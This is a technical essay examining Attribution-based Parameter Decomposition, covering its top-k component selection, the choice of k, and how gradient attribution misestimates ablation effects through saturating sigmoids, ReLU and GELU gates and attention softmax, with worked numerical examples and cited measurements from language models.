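Training a kept component to reproduce the output usually raises its score on similar inputs, which makes APD more likely to keep it next time. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, said in episode 41 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025) that components specialise this way. Early in training, two components may each hold part of the same mechanism. One will score slightly higher, and the cut-off makes that lead grow.

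Suppose a network has a single weight with a target value of 1, an input of 1, and two components, 0.55 and 0.45, with k = 1 and no simplicity term. APD keeps the 0.55 component. With the faithfulness and minimality terms weighted equally and a step size of 0.1, the minimality term raises this component to 0.64 on the first step. The components now sum to 1.09, so on the next step the faithfulness term lowers both by 0.018, while the minimality term raises the kept component by 0.072. This leaves them at 0.694 and 0.432, and they continue towards 1 and 0.

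It doesn't matter which component ends up with the weight in this example, but it can matter when there are two mechanisms. For example, a network might copy two inputs to two outputs, with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally common. Its weight matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the decomposition should have one component for each diagonal entry. But if component A starts with 0.6 and 0.7 on the diagonal and component B with 0.4 and 0.3, A has the higher score on both inputs. With k = 1, APD then always keeps A and trains it to copy both inputs.

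The simplicity term can fail to prevent this, even though it is meant to penalize A for having rank two. With $p=1$, a simplicity weight of 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the squared error, training settles with 0.9 in both of A's entries and 0.1 in both of B's. The average loss is 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the correct decomposition. Gradient descent can't reach the correct decomposition from there, because no small change to A or B makes B score higher than A on either input. Raising the simplicity weight above 0.5 would shrink A enough for B to overtake it, which could let the two separate.

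Too much weight on simplicity also causes problems. The blog post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* applies APD to a network that simply copies its input, with inputs pointing in all directions equally often. When the minimality term has little weight, APD spreads the map thinly over all the components. The simplicity term applies only to kept components, and shrinking a component lowers its penalty, whatever its rank. With 100 equal shares, k = 1 and $p=0.9$, the penalty is about 63 times lower than if one component held the whole map, although the sparse forward pass then gives almost no output. When the minimality term has a large weight, APD keeps using the same few components, which together reproduce the map. In the post, dividing the simplicity penalty by the component's size produces visibly low-rank components even when minimality has little weight, but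 the sparse forward pass remains inaccurate.

Filan raised another doubt about the feedback. Top-k limits the number of active components on each input, not the total number of components. If APD keeps components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another, both sets will improve, but it isn't clear why they would share a mechanism that the target network uses on both inputs. Sharkey answered roughly that imitating the same mechanism draws the two sets together. The faithfulness term gives a firmer reason, because two full copies of a mechanism sum to twice its weights. A third component could subtract the surplus, like the leftover component in the two-weight example, but if the scores were accurate, APD would keep that component active and it would spoil the output.

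### One cut-off for the whole batch

The simplest version of top-k keeps the same number of components on every input. This works badly for APD's test networks. For example, the compressed computation network has 50 hidden neurons and learns to output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 input features. Each feature is active (nonzero) with probability 0.01, independently of the others. An input has one active feature on average, but 37% of inputs have none and 26% have two or more. Keeping exactly one component would be wrong for that 63% of inputs.

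APD therefore uses batch top-k, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced for a different kind of decomposition. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations from a large set of learned directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Batch top-k pools the latents' values across a batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest, so the number kept can vary from input to input. In one autoencoder, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts were for the marker that begins a text, whose activations contain little information.

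*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between ordinary and batch top-k using Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty on each active latent. Ordinary top-k sets a separate penalty for each input so that every input has k active latents. Batch top-k applies the same penalty across the batch, and each input activates however many latents contribute enough to outweigh it.

The drawback of batch top-k is that what it keeps for one input depends on the rest of the batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training by switching to a fixed threshold, which is the lowest value batch top-k kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. Researchers still train autoencoders this way, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Braun and colleagues kept batch top-k when they evaluated APD's components. To count the components active on single-feature inputs,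 they ran batch top-k on ordinary data and then picked out those inputs.

Batch top-k also allows k to be a fraction. The APD paper uses these settings, shown next to the expected number of active features. The researchers wrote the last network's weights by hand, with four control inputs that each switch on a different function.

| Network | k | Expected active features per input | Components kept per batch | Expected active features per batch |
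|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition model, 5 features | 0.211 | 0.25 | 432 | 512 |
| Superposition model, 40 features | 1 | 2 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Compressed computation, one or two layers | 1.28 | 1 | 2,621 | 2,048 |
| Hand-coded functions | 0.2217 | 0.2 | 2,217 | 2,000 |

k should match the number of components the network needs, which can be smaller than the number of active features. In the pentagon network with a bias of −0.35, for example, a lone feature with a value below 0.35 produces no output, so it needs no component and all the scores are zero. The first two settings may therefore be high enough, even though they leave some active features without a component.

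In the 40-feature model, APD keeps only half as many components as there are active features. If scores grow in proportion to a feature's value, the components it drops will mostly be those for the features with the smallest values. Feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the smaller half of them contributes only an eighth of the total sum of squares, and leaving it out adds fairly little to the squared error.

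### Comparing scores between inputs

The score estimates an absolute change in the output, so it tends to be larger on inputs with large outputs. A single cut-off for the batch does not adjust for this, so a score of 0.5 counts as the same amount of evidence on every input.

Suppose a batch contains two inputs and k = 1, so batch top-k selects the two highest scores across the batch. The components score 3, 1 and 0 on the first input and 0.8, 0.1 and 0 on the second. Both selected scores come from the first input, so the sparse forward pass for the second runs with no active components, even though one component accounts for nearly all of the output on that input.

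This makes sense if the aim is to reduce the total squared error. The squared score estimates the error from removing a component, so rejecting the component that scored 1 would add about 1 to the total, while rejecting the one that scored 0.8 would add only about 0.64. It makes less sense for deciding which components the network uses on the second input, since that shouldn't depend on whether another input in the batch has larger scores. Comparing scores across inputs is also uneven because they can overestimate the true effects by different factors on different inputs, as they did in the pentagon example.

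### Choosing k

Braun and colleagues report that the loss term weights significantly affect the outcome, and that k does too, to a lesser extent. Changes to the learning rate schedule, number of steps and batch size mattered much less. Their most detailed evidence about k comes from the one-layer compressed computation network, which they decomposed with two settings.

The natural setting is k = 1, the average number of active features per input. The paper uses k = 1.28 so that almost no batch has more active features than places. Its explanation uses a batch size of 256, which gives 327 places for an average of 256 active features, with a standard deviation of about 16. But its training details give a batch size of 2,048. Random variation is relatively smaller in a larger batch, so k = 1.1 would have given the same margin of 4.5 standard deviations. At k = 1.28, the average batch has 573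 more places than active features.

APD fills those extra places by splitting some features' computations across multiple components. With k = 1.28, the decomposition closely matches the target for all 100 features. But when Braun and colleagues allowed only one component on inputs with one active feature, the error became large for a sizeable minority of the features. These were generally the features for which batch top-k had been activating more than one component, each of which held only part of the computation.

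Training with k = 1 reduced this problem but worsened the opposite one, with more components carrying two complete computations. At k = 1, about half of all batches have more active features than places. When two features are active on the same input, a component that handles both takes up only one place, so training favours such components despite their higher simplicity penalty. The two-layer network showed the same trade-off.

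Forcing every component to have rank one in each layer largely removed the conflict. In the two-layer network, a rank-one component can't fully represent the computations for two features, so a low k no longer causes two features to share a component. The splitting also almost disappeared, even with k still at 1.28. But this solution relies on knowing that the real mechanisms have rank one, and a mechanism of higher rank would have to be divided among several components.

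The same network may contain a mechanism like that. APD divided the matrix that carries the hidden neurons' results to the output into about 100 pieces, one per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed that matrix with SPD, one of APD's successors, and found 50 subcomponents that seem to act together as one mechanism of rank 50. They believe APD's version was wrong because k was poorly chosen. Some arithmetic supports this. If each active feature needs its own component and every input with an active feature also needs the shared one, the average is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 components per input, so a k of 1.28 is too small for that solution.

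The right k depends on the decomposition one is trying to find. Sharkey told Filan that the team could search for values of k that recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks. Researchers can't check k this way in a network whose mechanisms are unknown.

Filan suggested choosing k by description length, since APD's losses come from the principle that the shortest explanation is best. Braun and colleagues calculate how many bits it takes to describe which components are active on an input. Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, or about 7 bits for 130 components, and describing the strength of its effect takes another $\alpha$ bits for each of its ranks. A description with fewer active components is shorter, but it may need components of higher rank or reproduce the output less accurately.

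Sharkey replied that one first has to decide how much error to accept and how simple the components should be. One also has to choose $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, the shortest description is the whole network as one component, while a very large $\alpha$ breaks everything into rank-one pieces. Description length can therefore rule out settings that are worse in every respect, but it is unlikely to identify a single value of k.

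### Components that are never kept

The feedback between selection and training can also cause components to "die", meaning that no input in the training data can activate them any more. Braun and colleagues found that this happens often. Once APD stops keeping a component, the minimality term no longer improves it, so it is unlikely to catch up with the components that APD keeps.

They solved this by starting with spare components, which is why the networks that compute 100 functions had 130 or 200 components. Sharkey expected that a method like this would need closer to twice as many components as mechanisms than to a hundred times as many. Even twice as many would take a lot of memory, because each component uses so much.

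Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, and Bussmann and colleagues address it more directly by training the most promising dead latents, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the error that the active latents leave. This gives the dead latents a training signal even though they play no part in the main reconstruction. APD's loss has no equivalent term. Its dead components still count towards the faithfulness sum, so they can hold whatever weights the others lack. In the copying example above, component B held the missing 0.1 from each entry, and because APD never selected B, the simplicity term never penalised it for having rank two.

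### Removing one component and removing nearly all of them

Each score estimates the effect of removing one component from the full network. The sparse forward pass removes all the rejected components together, about 129 on an average input in the 130-component network. Low individual scores don't guarantee that removing those components together is harmless.

Suppose a network has 100 components and one output. Top-k keeps two components and rejects the other 98, which score 0.01 each. To first order, removing any one of the 98 changes the output by 0.01, but the score doesn't indicate whether the output goes up or down. If all 98 changes have the same sign, the linear estimate of their joint effect is 0.98. If half are positive and half negative, it is 0. With random signs, it is typically about $\sqrt{98}\times 0.01 \approx 0.1$. The same range applies to a network with many outputs, where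 the score measures only the size of each component's effect and not its direction.

The missing information would be easy to recover. Inner products are additive, so the inner product of the gradient with the sum of the rejected components gives a linear estimate of their joint effect. APD's formula loses the direction of the changes only in its last step, when it squares them and averages over the outputs.

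Curvature is harder to deal with. The second-order term for removing 98 components together includes 98 contributions from individual components and 4,753 from pairs. Measuring each single removal exactly would not give the pair contributions. The sparse forward pass is also so far from the complete network that higher-order terms may matter too.

The sparse forward pass actually removes the components, unlike the scores, so the minimality term includes the full error from removing them together. But training corrects that error by changing the two kept components. If the other 98 jointly supplied 0.98 of the output, the kept ones would learn to supply it instead. Braun and colleagues suspect that a milder version of this happened in the superposition model. The target's output includes some interference between features, and the kept components have to reproduce it without the components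 that cause it. Each may have learned small amounts of the other mechanisms as a result, which would help explain why the main part of each component was somewhat too small.

### Penalising scores instead of choosing k

APD originally had no k. The first version calculated the same scores but added a penalty on all of them to the loss:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}|A_c(x)|^{p}, \qquad p\le 1$$

With an $L_p$ penalty, the simplicity term multiplies each component's rank penalty by $|A_c(x)|^p$ instead of the 0 or 1 from top-k. No component is simply active or inactive, and the number with a noticeable score can vary freely between inputs.

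The exponent has to be below 1 for the penalty to favour a few large scores over many small ones. Suppose a network has one output and its components sum to the target's weights. Their inner products with the gradient then have a fixed total, say 1. With $p=1$, the penalty is 1 whether a single component scores 1 or a hundred score 0.01 each. With $p=0.5$, the penalty is still 1 for the single component but 10 for the hundred, and the pressure to shrink a score is ten times as strong at 0.01 as at 1.

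The $L_p$ version tends to shrink small scores to zero, but top-k doesn't encourage this. Filan asked why APD doesn't train the rejected components to matter less on the inputs where it rejects them. Sharkey thought the idea could be useful but didn't recall trying it with top-k, and said the $L_p$ version does something similar, though not equivalent.

The $L_p$ version relies even more heavily on the scores. Its losses, as Braun and colleagues write them, don't include a sparse forward pass, so training never measures the effect of removing the low-scoring components. If the gradient misses a large effect, a component can have that effect without being penalized. The same gradient error can cause top-k to select the wrong components, but the resulting error appears in the minimality term.

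With the penalty, one still has to decide how many components should be active, but indirectly, by choosing its weight and exponent. Bussmann and colleagues say an advantage of batch top-k is that one can set the average number of active latents directly, without running many trials to find the penalty that produces it. This is an advantage for APD only if one knows what the number should be.

Braun and colleagues moved to top-k because their early attempts with the $L_p$ penalty worked less well, and they don't know why. They didn't explore the penalty thoroughly and wrote that they might return to it. By the time they published, they suspected that top-k was causing some of the mixing of mechanisms in their results, and Sharkey told Filan that one of his goals for the next version was to remove k.

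## How do saturating activations and ReLU gates mislead the estimate?

Top-k selection and the $L_p$ penalty both use the scores uncorrected, so a wrong score can change which components APD trains. As noted earlier, a component that spans several layers is counted more than once. Even a component confined to a single matrix can get a wrong score, because downstream neurons may level off, switch off or switch on as the component is removed.

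Let $g(\gamma)$ be the slope of an output with respect to a component's dial when the dial stands at $\gamma$. Removing the component turns the dial from 1 to 0, which lowers the output by the average of these slopes:

$$f_o(x,\theta^*)-f_o(x,\theta^*-P_c)=\int_0^1 g(\gamma)\,d\gamma$$

Gradient attribution uses only $g(1)$, the slope at the component's full setting. The estimate is exact if the slope stays the same as the component is scaled down to zero, which means that no gate changes state and the output is linear in the component. The score is too small if the output is flatter at the full setting than on average, and too large if it is steeper.

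The examples below use numbers calculated from APD's formula, not measured in trained networks. Each example has a single output, so a component's score is the size of $g(1)$.

### Saturation and redundancy

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is steep around zero and almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. Suppose components A and B each add 4 to a sigmoid's input, for a total of 8. The output is then 0.9997 and the slope is 0.000335, so each component scores 4 × 0.000335 = 0.0013.

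Removing one component leaves an input of 4 and an output of 0.982, so the true effect is 0.018, about 13 times the score. Removing both lowers the output to 0.5, a change of 0.50. The linear estimate of this joint effect is 0.0027, too small by a factor of nearly 190.

Suppose a third component, C, adds 0.01 directly to the output. Its score of 0.01 is exact and higher than the other two scores. With k = 1, top-k keeps C, and the sparse forward pass gives 0.51 when the target gives 1.01. Keeping A instead would have given 0.98.

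Exact ablation effects would have given the right choice here, since 0.018 is more than 0.01. But they would give the wrong one if C added 0.1 instead. C would then have the largest effect of the three, even though keeping only C would give 0.60 and keeping only A would give 0.98, which is closer to the target of 1.10. So the error comes partly from the gradient and partly from the redundancy between A and B, which misleads any method that removes one component at a time.

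Redundancy also makes it unclear which components are active. Suppose we accept errors of up to 0.02. If we keep A, the output stays between 0.982 and 0.9997 wherever we set B's dial, so A alone satisfies the strict definition. By the same argument, so does B alone, but keeping neither fails. There are therefore two equally small active sets, and whether A is active on this input has no single answer. Top-k still has to pick one component, and because the scores are tied, a tiny difference between the components decides which one it trains.

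If A and B always occur together, APD could merge them into one component that adds 8. That would remove the redundancy, but the merged component would score only 0.0027 even though its true effect is 0.50.

Saturation also varies between inputs. On an input where A adds 4 and B adds nothing, A scores 0.071, which is 53 times its score when B is present. Batch top-k may therefore keep A on this input but drop both components on the input where they occur together, even though the network needs at least one of them in both cases.

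A sigmoid can also produce scores that are too large. Suppose the bias is −4 and a component adds 4, so the sigmoid's input is 0, where its slope is steepest. The component scores 1.0, and removing it changes the output by 0.48. Removing A when it acted alone with no bias also changed the output by 0.48, but A scored 0.071, about 14 times lower.

Braun and colleagues warn that first-order estimates become unreliable when gradients are small, for example when the softmax in an attention layer is saturated. They suggest this as one reason why APD might not be robust.

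### Closed ReLUs hide suppression

A ReLU acts as a gate that is open when its input is positive and closed when its input is negative. When the gate is closed, its output and slope are both zero. The table shows two neurons that each receive contributions from two components.

| Contributions | Output | Gradient attributions | Actual effects of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
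| 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

In the first row, the input is −2, so the gate is closed and both components score 0. The score is right for the first component, because removing it lowers the input further and the output stays at 0. But removing the second component leaves an input of 3, which opens the gate and raises the output from 0 to 3.

Under the strict definition, the smallest active set contains only the second component, which suppresses the neuron. If we keep the first component and turn the second one's dial down to $\gamma$, the input is $3-5\gamma$, which becomes positive once $\gamma$ falls below 0.6. If we keep the second component, the output stays at 0 whatever the first one's setting. Top-k can't find this set because both components have the same score.

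The sparse forward pass doesn't reveal this mistake either. It removes both components together, which gives an input of 0 and the correct output, so the minimality term is zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues mention closed ReLUs as one reason why a network doesn't use all its parameters on every input, since a neuron that doesn't activate has no effect downstream. The neuron's outgoing weights are therefore unused on that input, but some of its incoming weights may be keeping it closed.

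Closed gates also weaken APD's protection against made-up components. Suppose the target network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2)$ with weights (−2, 3), and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. A sensible decomposition is (−2, 0) and (0, 3). Another decomposition with the same sum is (3, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 3), where 3 and −5 are arbitrary numbers that add up to −2.

On (1, 0), the gate is closed and every component in either decomposition scores 0. On (0, 1), only (0, 3) has a nonzero score. With batch top-k set to an average of 0.5 components per input, APD keeps (0, 3) on the second input and nothing on the first. The faithfulness and minimality terms are zero for both decompositions. The simplicity term is also the same for both, because it penalises only components that APD keeps, and APD never keeps the made-up ones. The loss therefore does not favour the sensible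 decomposition.

An input with both features on would show the difference between the two decompositions. On (1, 1), the target outputs 1, so the gate is open. The made-up decomposition then has three components with scores of 3, 5 and 3, while the sensible one has two with scores of 2 and 3. But such inputs are rare in sparse data, and the sparser the data, the less often they can correct the decomposition.

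### Open ReLUs can reverse the ranking

In the second row of the table, the contributions are 3 and −2, so the output is 1. The gate is open with a slope of 1, so the components score 3 and 2. Scaling the first component down to two thirds of its full value closes the gate, and scaling it down further changes nothing. Removing it lowers the output only from 1 to 0, so its score of 3 overstates its true effect of 1. Removing the second component leaves the gate open, so its score of 2 is exact.

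The scores therefore rank the components in the wrong order. With k = 1, top-k keeps the first component, and the sparse forward pass gives 3, an error of 2. Keeping only the second component would give 0, an error of 1. Neither component alone describes the computation well, since the strict definition requires both.

Training can hide the disagreement. If APD keeps only the first component on this input, the minimality term pushes its contribution from 3 down towards 1, while the faithfulness term adjusts both components to keep their sum correct. This probably leaves one component that contributes the net amount. That is harmless if the two contributions always occur together, but if the −2 comes from a separate mechanism that the network also uses on other inputs, APD has mixed part of that mechanism into the first component.

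When a ReLU is open, a component's score is exact if the other contributions would keep the gate open without it. Otherwise, removing the component closes the gate, so its true effect is the neuron's whole output, however large its contribution is. For example, if a component contributes 100 to a neuron and the other contributions sum to −99, the component's score is 100, but removing it changes the output by 1.

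For components feeding a single ReLU, the slope at the current input can overstate the effect of a positive contribution but can't understate it, because ReLU is convex (its slope never decreases as its input rises). The reverse is true for a negative contribution. Gradient attribution therefore tends to rank components that excite a neuron too high and components that suppress it too low. In a deeper network this bias can take other forms, for example when a neuron suppresses another neuron.

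### Smooth gates can give the wrong sign

The language models GPT-2 and Pythia use a smoother gate called GELU. It multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For large positive inputs, the output is nearly equal to the input, and for large negative inputs, it is nearly zero. In between, the output reaches a minimum of −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, and the slope is negative to the left of this minimum.

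Suppose a component supplies a GELU's entire input of −1. The output is −0.159 and the slope is about −0.083. Removing the component raises the input to 0 and the output to 0, a change of +0.159. The linear estimate of this change is the slope times the input increase of 1, or about −0.083, which has the wrong sign and is about half the true size.

APD squares its estimates, so the sign doesn't matter if the component affects the output only through this neuron. But a component can affect an output by several routes, and APD adds the estimates for these routes before squaring. Suppose the same component also contributes −0.083 directly to the output. Removing it would raise the output by 0.159 through the neuron and by 0.083 directly, for a total of 0.242. In the linear estimate, the two changes cancel, so the component scores 0.

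A smooth gate makes suppression easier to detect. With contributions of 3 and −5, a GELU has an input of −2 and a slope of −0.085. The components score 0.26 and 0.43, whereas both would score 0 with a ReLU. Their true effects are 0.05 and 3.04, so the order is now right. However, the suppressing component's score is still about seven times too small, and a component that added 0.5 directly to the output would outrank it. The estimate also has the wrong sign, because removing the suppressing component would raise the output by 3.04, not lower it by 0.43 as the slope implies.

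### Closed gates also filter out interference

The zero score that a closed gate produces is often correct, and networks that store many features in few dimensions depend on gates being closed.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −0.6 and is irrelevant to the current input. A hundred idle components interfere with it, half adding 0.01 each to its input and half subtracting 0.01 each. These contributions cancel, so the total is −0.6, the gate is closed, and all hundred components score 0. Even if an adversary removes every component that pushes the input down, the input rises by only 0.5, to −0.1, and the gate stays closed. No combination of full or partial removals can open it, so the components are inactive under the strict definition.

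Whether a zero score is safe depends on what keeps the gate closed. Here it is mainly the bias, which APD treats as always active and never removes. In the example with contributions of 3 and −5, it was the component contributing −5. A zero score is safe for a single component if removing it can't open the gate, and for a whole group if the group's negative contributions add up to less, in magnitude, than the distance between the neuron's input and zero. With a thousand idle components of this size, as in the example from the first section, an adversary could easily open the gate by choosing which ones to remove.

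Theoretical constructions suggest that networks could use gates this way on a large scale. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes, for every pair of features, whether both are present, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the features with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1. It activates only if at least two features in its subset are present.

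If exactly one of those features is present, the neuron's input is 1 − 1 = 0 and its output is 0. All its incoming weights get a score of 0, by the usual convention that a ReLU's slope at zero is zero. This is correct for any combination of removals, because the weights are all positive and removing some of them can only lower the neuron's input. If two features are present, the input is 1 and the two weights that carry them each get a score of 1. This is also correct, because removing either one lowers the output by 1.

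Some interference still gets through. A neuron that Hänni and colleagues use to detect features 1 and 2 may also read feature 3, so it activates when features 1 and 3 are present. They average over all the neurons that read both 1 and 2. Few of those also read feature 3, so the average error is small. The interference then has little effect on the output and gets a correspondingly small score, as top-k selection requires.

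A proof in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) relies more directly on ReLU gates. It shows that incorrect signals in a compressed network are very likely to stay below a small threshold, so a ReLU can remove them. Two successive ReLUs remove noise from two different sources.

Braun and colleagues point out that APD and transcoders filter out interference differently. A transcoder, which learns a simpler substitute for a layer's computation, uses a threshold that keeps a learned unit off when its input is too low. In APD, the attributions filter out interference because no gradient passes back through a closed ReLU gate.

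The gradient through a closed gate is zero whether the gate is close to opening or far from it, so interference and suppression both get a score of zero. That score is correct only for interference. Which of the two is more common in a trained network is an empirical question.

### Measurements in MLP layers

Researchers have compared gradient estimates with actual interventions in the MLP layers of language models, which contain neurons with gates like these. They tested attribution patching, which matches APD's score for a component in a single matrix. But they intervened on activations rather than parameter components, so the results apply only indirectly.

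Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, changed one token (a word or word fragment) in a prompt and recorded each neuron's new activation. They inserted these activations into the original run, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct next token. They compared this effect with the gradient estimate, both for the neuron's input to the GELU and for its output from it.

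| Model | Median error before the GELU | Median error after the GELU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% |

The errors before the GELU are five to nine times as large as those after it. Both signals pass through the same later layers to reach the output, so the neuron's own gate is the obvious explanation for most of the gap.

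Zhang and Wang draw a different conclusion from their wider results, attributing most of the error to the network's downstream response and almost none to the local curvature of the activation function. Their evidence is that a correction based on local curvature made the estimates much worse, with errors above 750%. But the correction, as they write it, is half the GELU's second derivative times the squared change in the neuron's input, which leaves out how strongly the output depends on the neuron. Without that factor, the correction would have the wrong size even if the GELU caused all of the error, so its failure is weak evidence about where the error comes from.

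Later layers matter too, especially when the change is large. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 45.6% for the output of an MLP layer, which comes after that layer's gates. Removing an activation may also be harder to estimate than replacing it. In tests on Gemma-2-2B's attention heads, the median error was 7.4% when a random token caused the change and 18.3% when Zhang and Wang set the activation to zero, which is closer to ablating a component. On one task with Pythia-410M, though, setting activations to zero gave a smaller error than replacing them with activations from another prompt.

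A median says nothing about the worst errors, which could be the ones that matter for selection. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used a measure that is more sensitive to them: the Pearson correlation between the estimated and actual effects of patching. They tested eight models on 100 pairs of prompts, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the outputs of MLP layers, the correlations were:

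| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 |

In GPT-2 Large, the estimates were essentially unrelated to the true effects, while in Gemma2-2B they were quite accurate. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the correlation was higher for GPT-2 Medium than for GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 Small, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found particularly poor estimates for the first MLP layer. Citing earlier work by Neel Nanda, they describe this layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector. Changing the layer's output changes the input to nearly every later layer, so errors can enter the estimate at many nonlinear steps.

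These correlations can't show how much of the error comes from MLP gates, because the signal also passes through attention and normalisation layers. The comparison before and after the GELU isolates the gates better. If the result also holds for parameter components, APD's scores should be less reliable for components in an MLP's input matrix than for those in its output matrix. The difference may be smaller than for single neurons, because a component can spread its effect over many neurons, and a small change to each neuron is less likely to open or close its gate.

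## What goes wrong in attention layers?

Language models move information between tokens in attention layers, which use a softmax as a gate. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head uses its query, key and value weights to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the softmax turns each token's scores into shares that add up to 1. The head's output for a token is the average of the value vectors, weighted by that token's shares. The query and key weights therefore determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value weights determine what information it takes.

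### A saturated softmax

Suppose a token can attend to two positions with scores of 10 and 0, so the first position's attention weight is 0.99995. One component in the key matrix supplies the entire score of 10.

With two positions, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the scores, so it saturates as in the previous section. The slope of the share with respect to the score is 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the change in the share when we remove the component is 10 × 0.000045 = 0.00045. But removing it makes both scores 0 and both shares 0.5, so the true change is 0.50, about 1,100 times as large.

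Gradient attribution doesn't make this error for value weights. Suppose a component of the value matrix gives the first position a value of 1, and the second position has a value of 0, so the head outputs 0.99995. Removing that component doesn't change the head's attention scores, so the shares stay fixed and the output is linear in the value weights. The component's attribution score is therefore 0.99995, which exactly matches its true effect on the output. That score is 2,200 times the key component's, although the true effect is only twice as large.

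Top-k selection therefore favours components that carry content over components that determine where it comes from. If a third component adds 0.001 directly to the output, it outranks the key component. With k = 2, the sparse forward pass keeps the value component and the third one, and outputs 0.501 instead of the target model's 1.001. APD's minimality term would then train the wrong component to correct the error, pushing the value component from 1 towards 2 to make up for the halved attention weight.

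Like a sigmoid, attention is flat at both very low and very high scores, so gradient attribution also underestimates components that keep the head from drawing on a position. A component that lowers a position's score from 0 to −10 gets an estimate of 0.00045, although the true change is 0.50.

A given attention score saturates the softmax less when there are more positions. With 512 positions, one score of 10 and the rest at 0, the position with the high score gets a share of 0.977. The estimate for the key component is then 0.22 and the true change is 0.98, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about four, compared with 1,100 in the two-position example. The top score would have to be about 16 to reach the same share as in that example.

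A general formula shows when the gradient disappears. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its share, and $g_j$ the rate at which the output changes with that share. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

This is close to zero if position $j$ has almost none of the attention, or almost all of it. It is also close to zero if the other positions with large shares contribute the same content, because then $g_j-g_k$ vanishes. When one score falls, the softmax moves the share to a position that supplies the same content. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

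In another example, three positions have attention scores of 10, 10 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and a separate component supplies each 10. Removing one of these components changes the output by 0.00002, while removing both changes it by 0.33. The linear estimate of each component's effect is only 0.00011, so gradient attribution would miss both. Exact ablation of one component at a time would also miss them, unlike in the two-position example.

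Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention shares in several language models. They found it in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on their thresholds for "similar content" and "large share", but they also checked the effect directly. In the cases they had identified, removing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output by more than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately.

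### Queries multiplied by keys

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so gradient attribution double-counts a component that contains both query and key weights, as it does components that span layers. Edin and colleagues give an example of the same error when the input changes, in which the estimated change is 360 and the true change is 180.

In a softmax, the double counting and the saturation have opposite effects. The table shows how much the first position's share changes when we remove the component that supplies its score $a$, with the other score held at 0.

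| Score $a$ | True change | Estimate, key weights only | Estimate, query and key weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00045 | 0.00091 |

Gradient attribution overestimates the effect of a component with both kinds of weights when scores are small, and greatly underestimates it when they are large. The estimate falls as the true effect rises, so among components like these, top-k can select the ones that matter less.

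Edin and colleagues halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies a query by a key. They acknowledge that this correction is too coarse when a component contributes unequally to the two. For example, suppose a component supplies 2 of a query of 6 and 1 of a key of 5. Removing it lowers the score from 30 to 4 × 4 = 16, a change of 14. The linear estimate of that change is 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16, which is too high by 2 × 1, the product of the component's own contributions to the query and key. Halving the estimate gives 8, which is too low by 6.

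This matters less if one component holds the whole mechanism. If a single component supplies both the score of 10 and the value of 1 in the two-position example, its estimated effect is 1.001 and its true effect is 1.000, because the value part dominates the estimate. Top-k then selects the query and key weights along with the value weights. But heads can plausibly use one attention pattern, such as attending to the previous token, to carry several kinds of content. The right decomposition might then put the pattern in its own component, where saturation would hide its effect.

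### AtP\* and the causes of missed nodes

Researchers already knew about the softmax problem from attribution patching when APD appeared. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of language models that matter but that gradients miss. Each part, called a node, is a single neuron or the query, key, value or output vector of a single attention head, at one token position. A node's true effect is the change in the model's loss when its activation is replaced with the one from a reference prompt. Measuring this for every node is impractical in a large model. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt.

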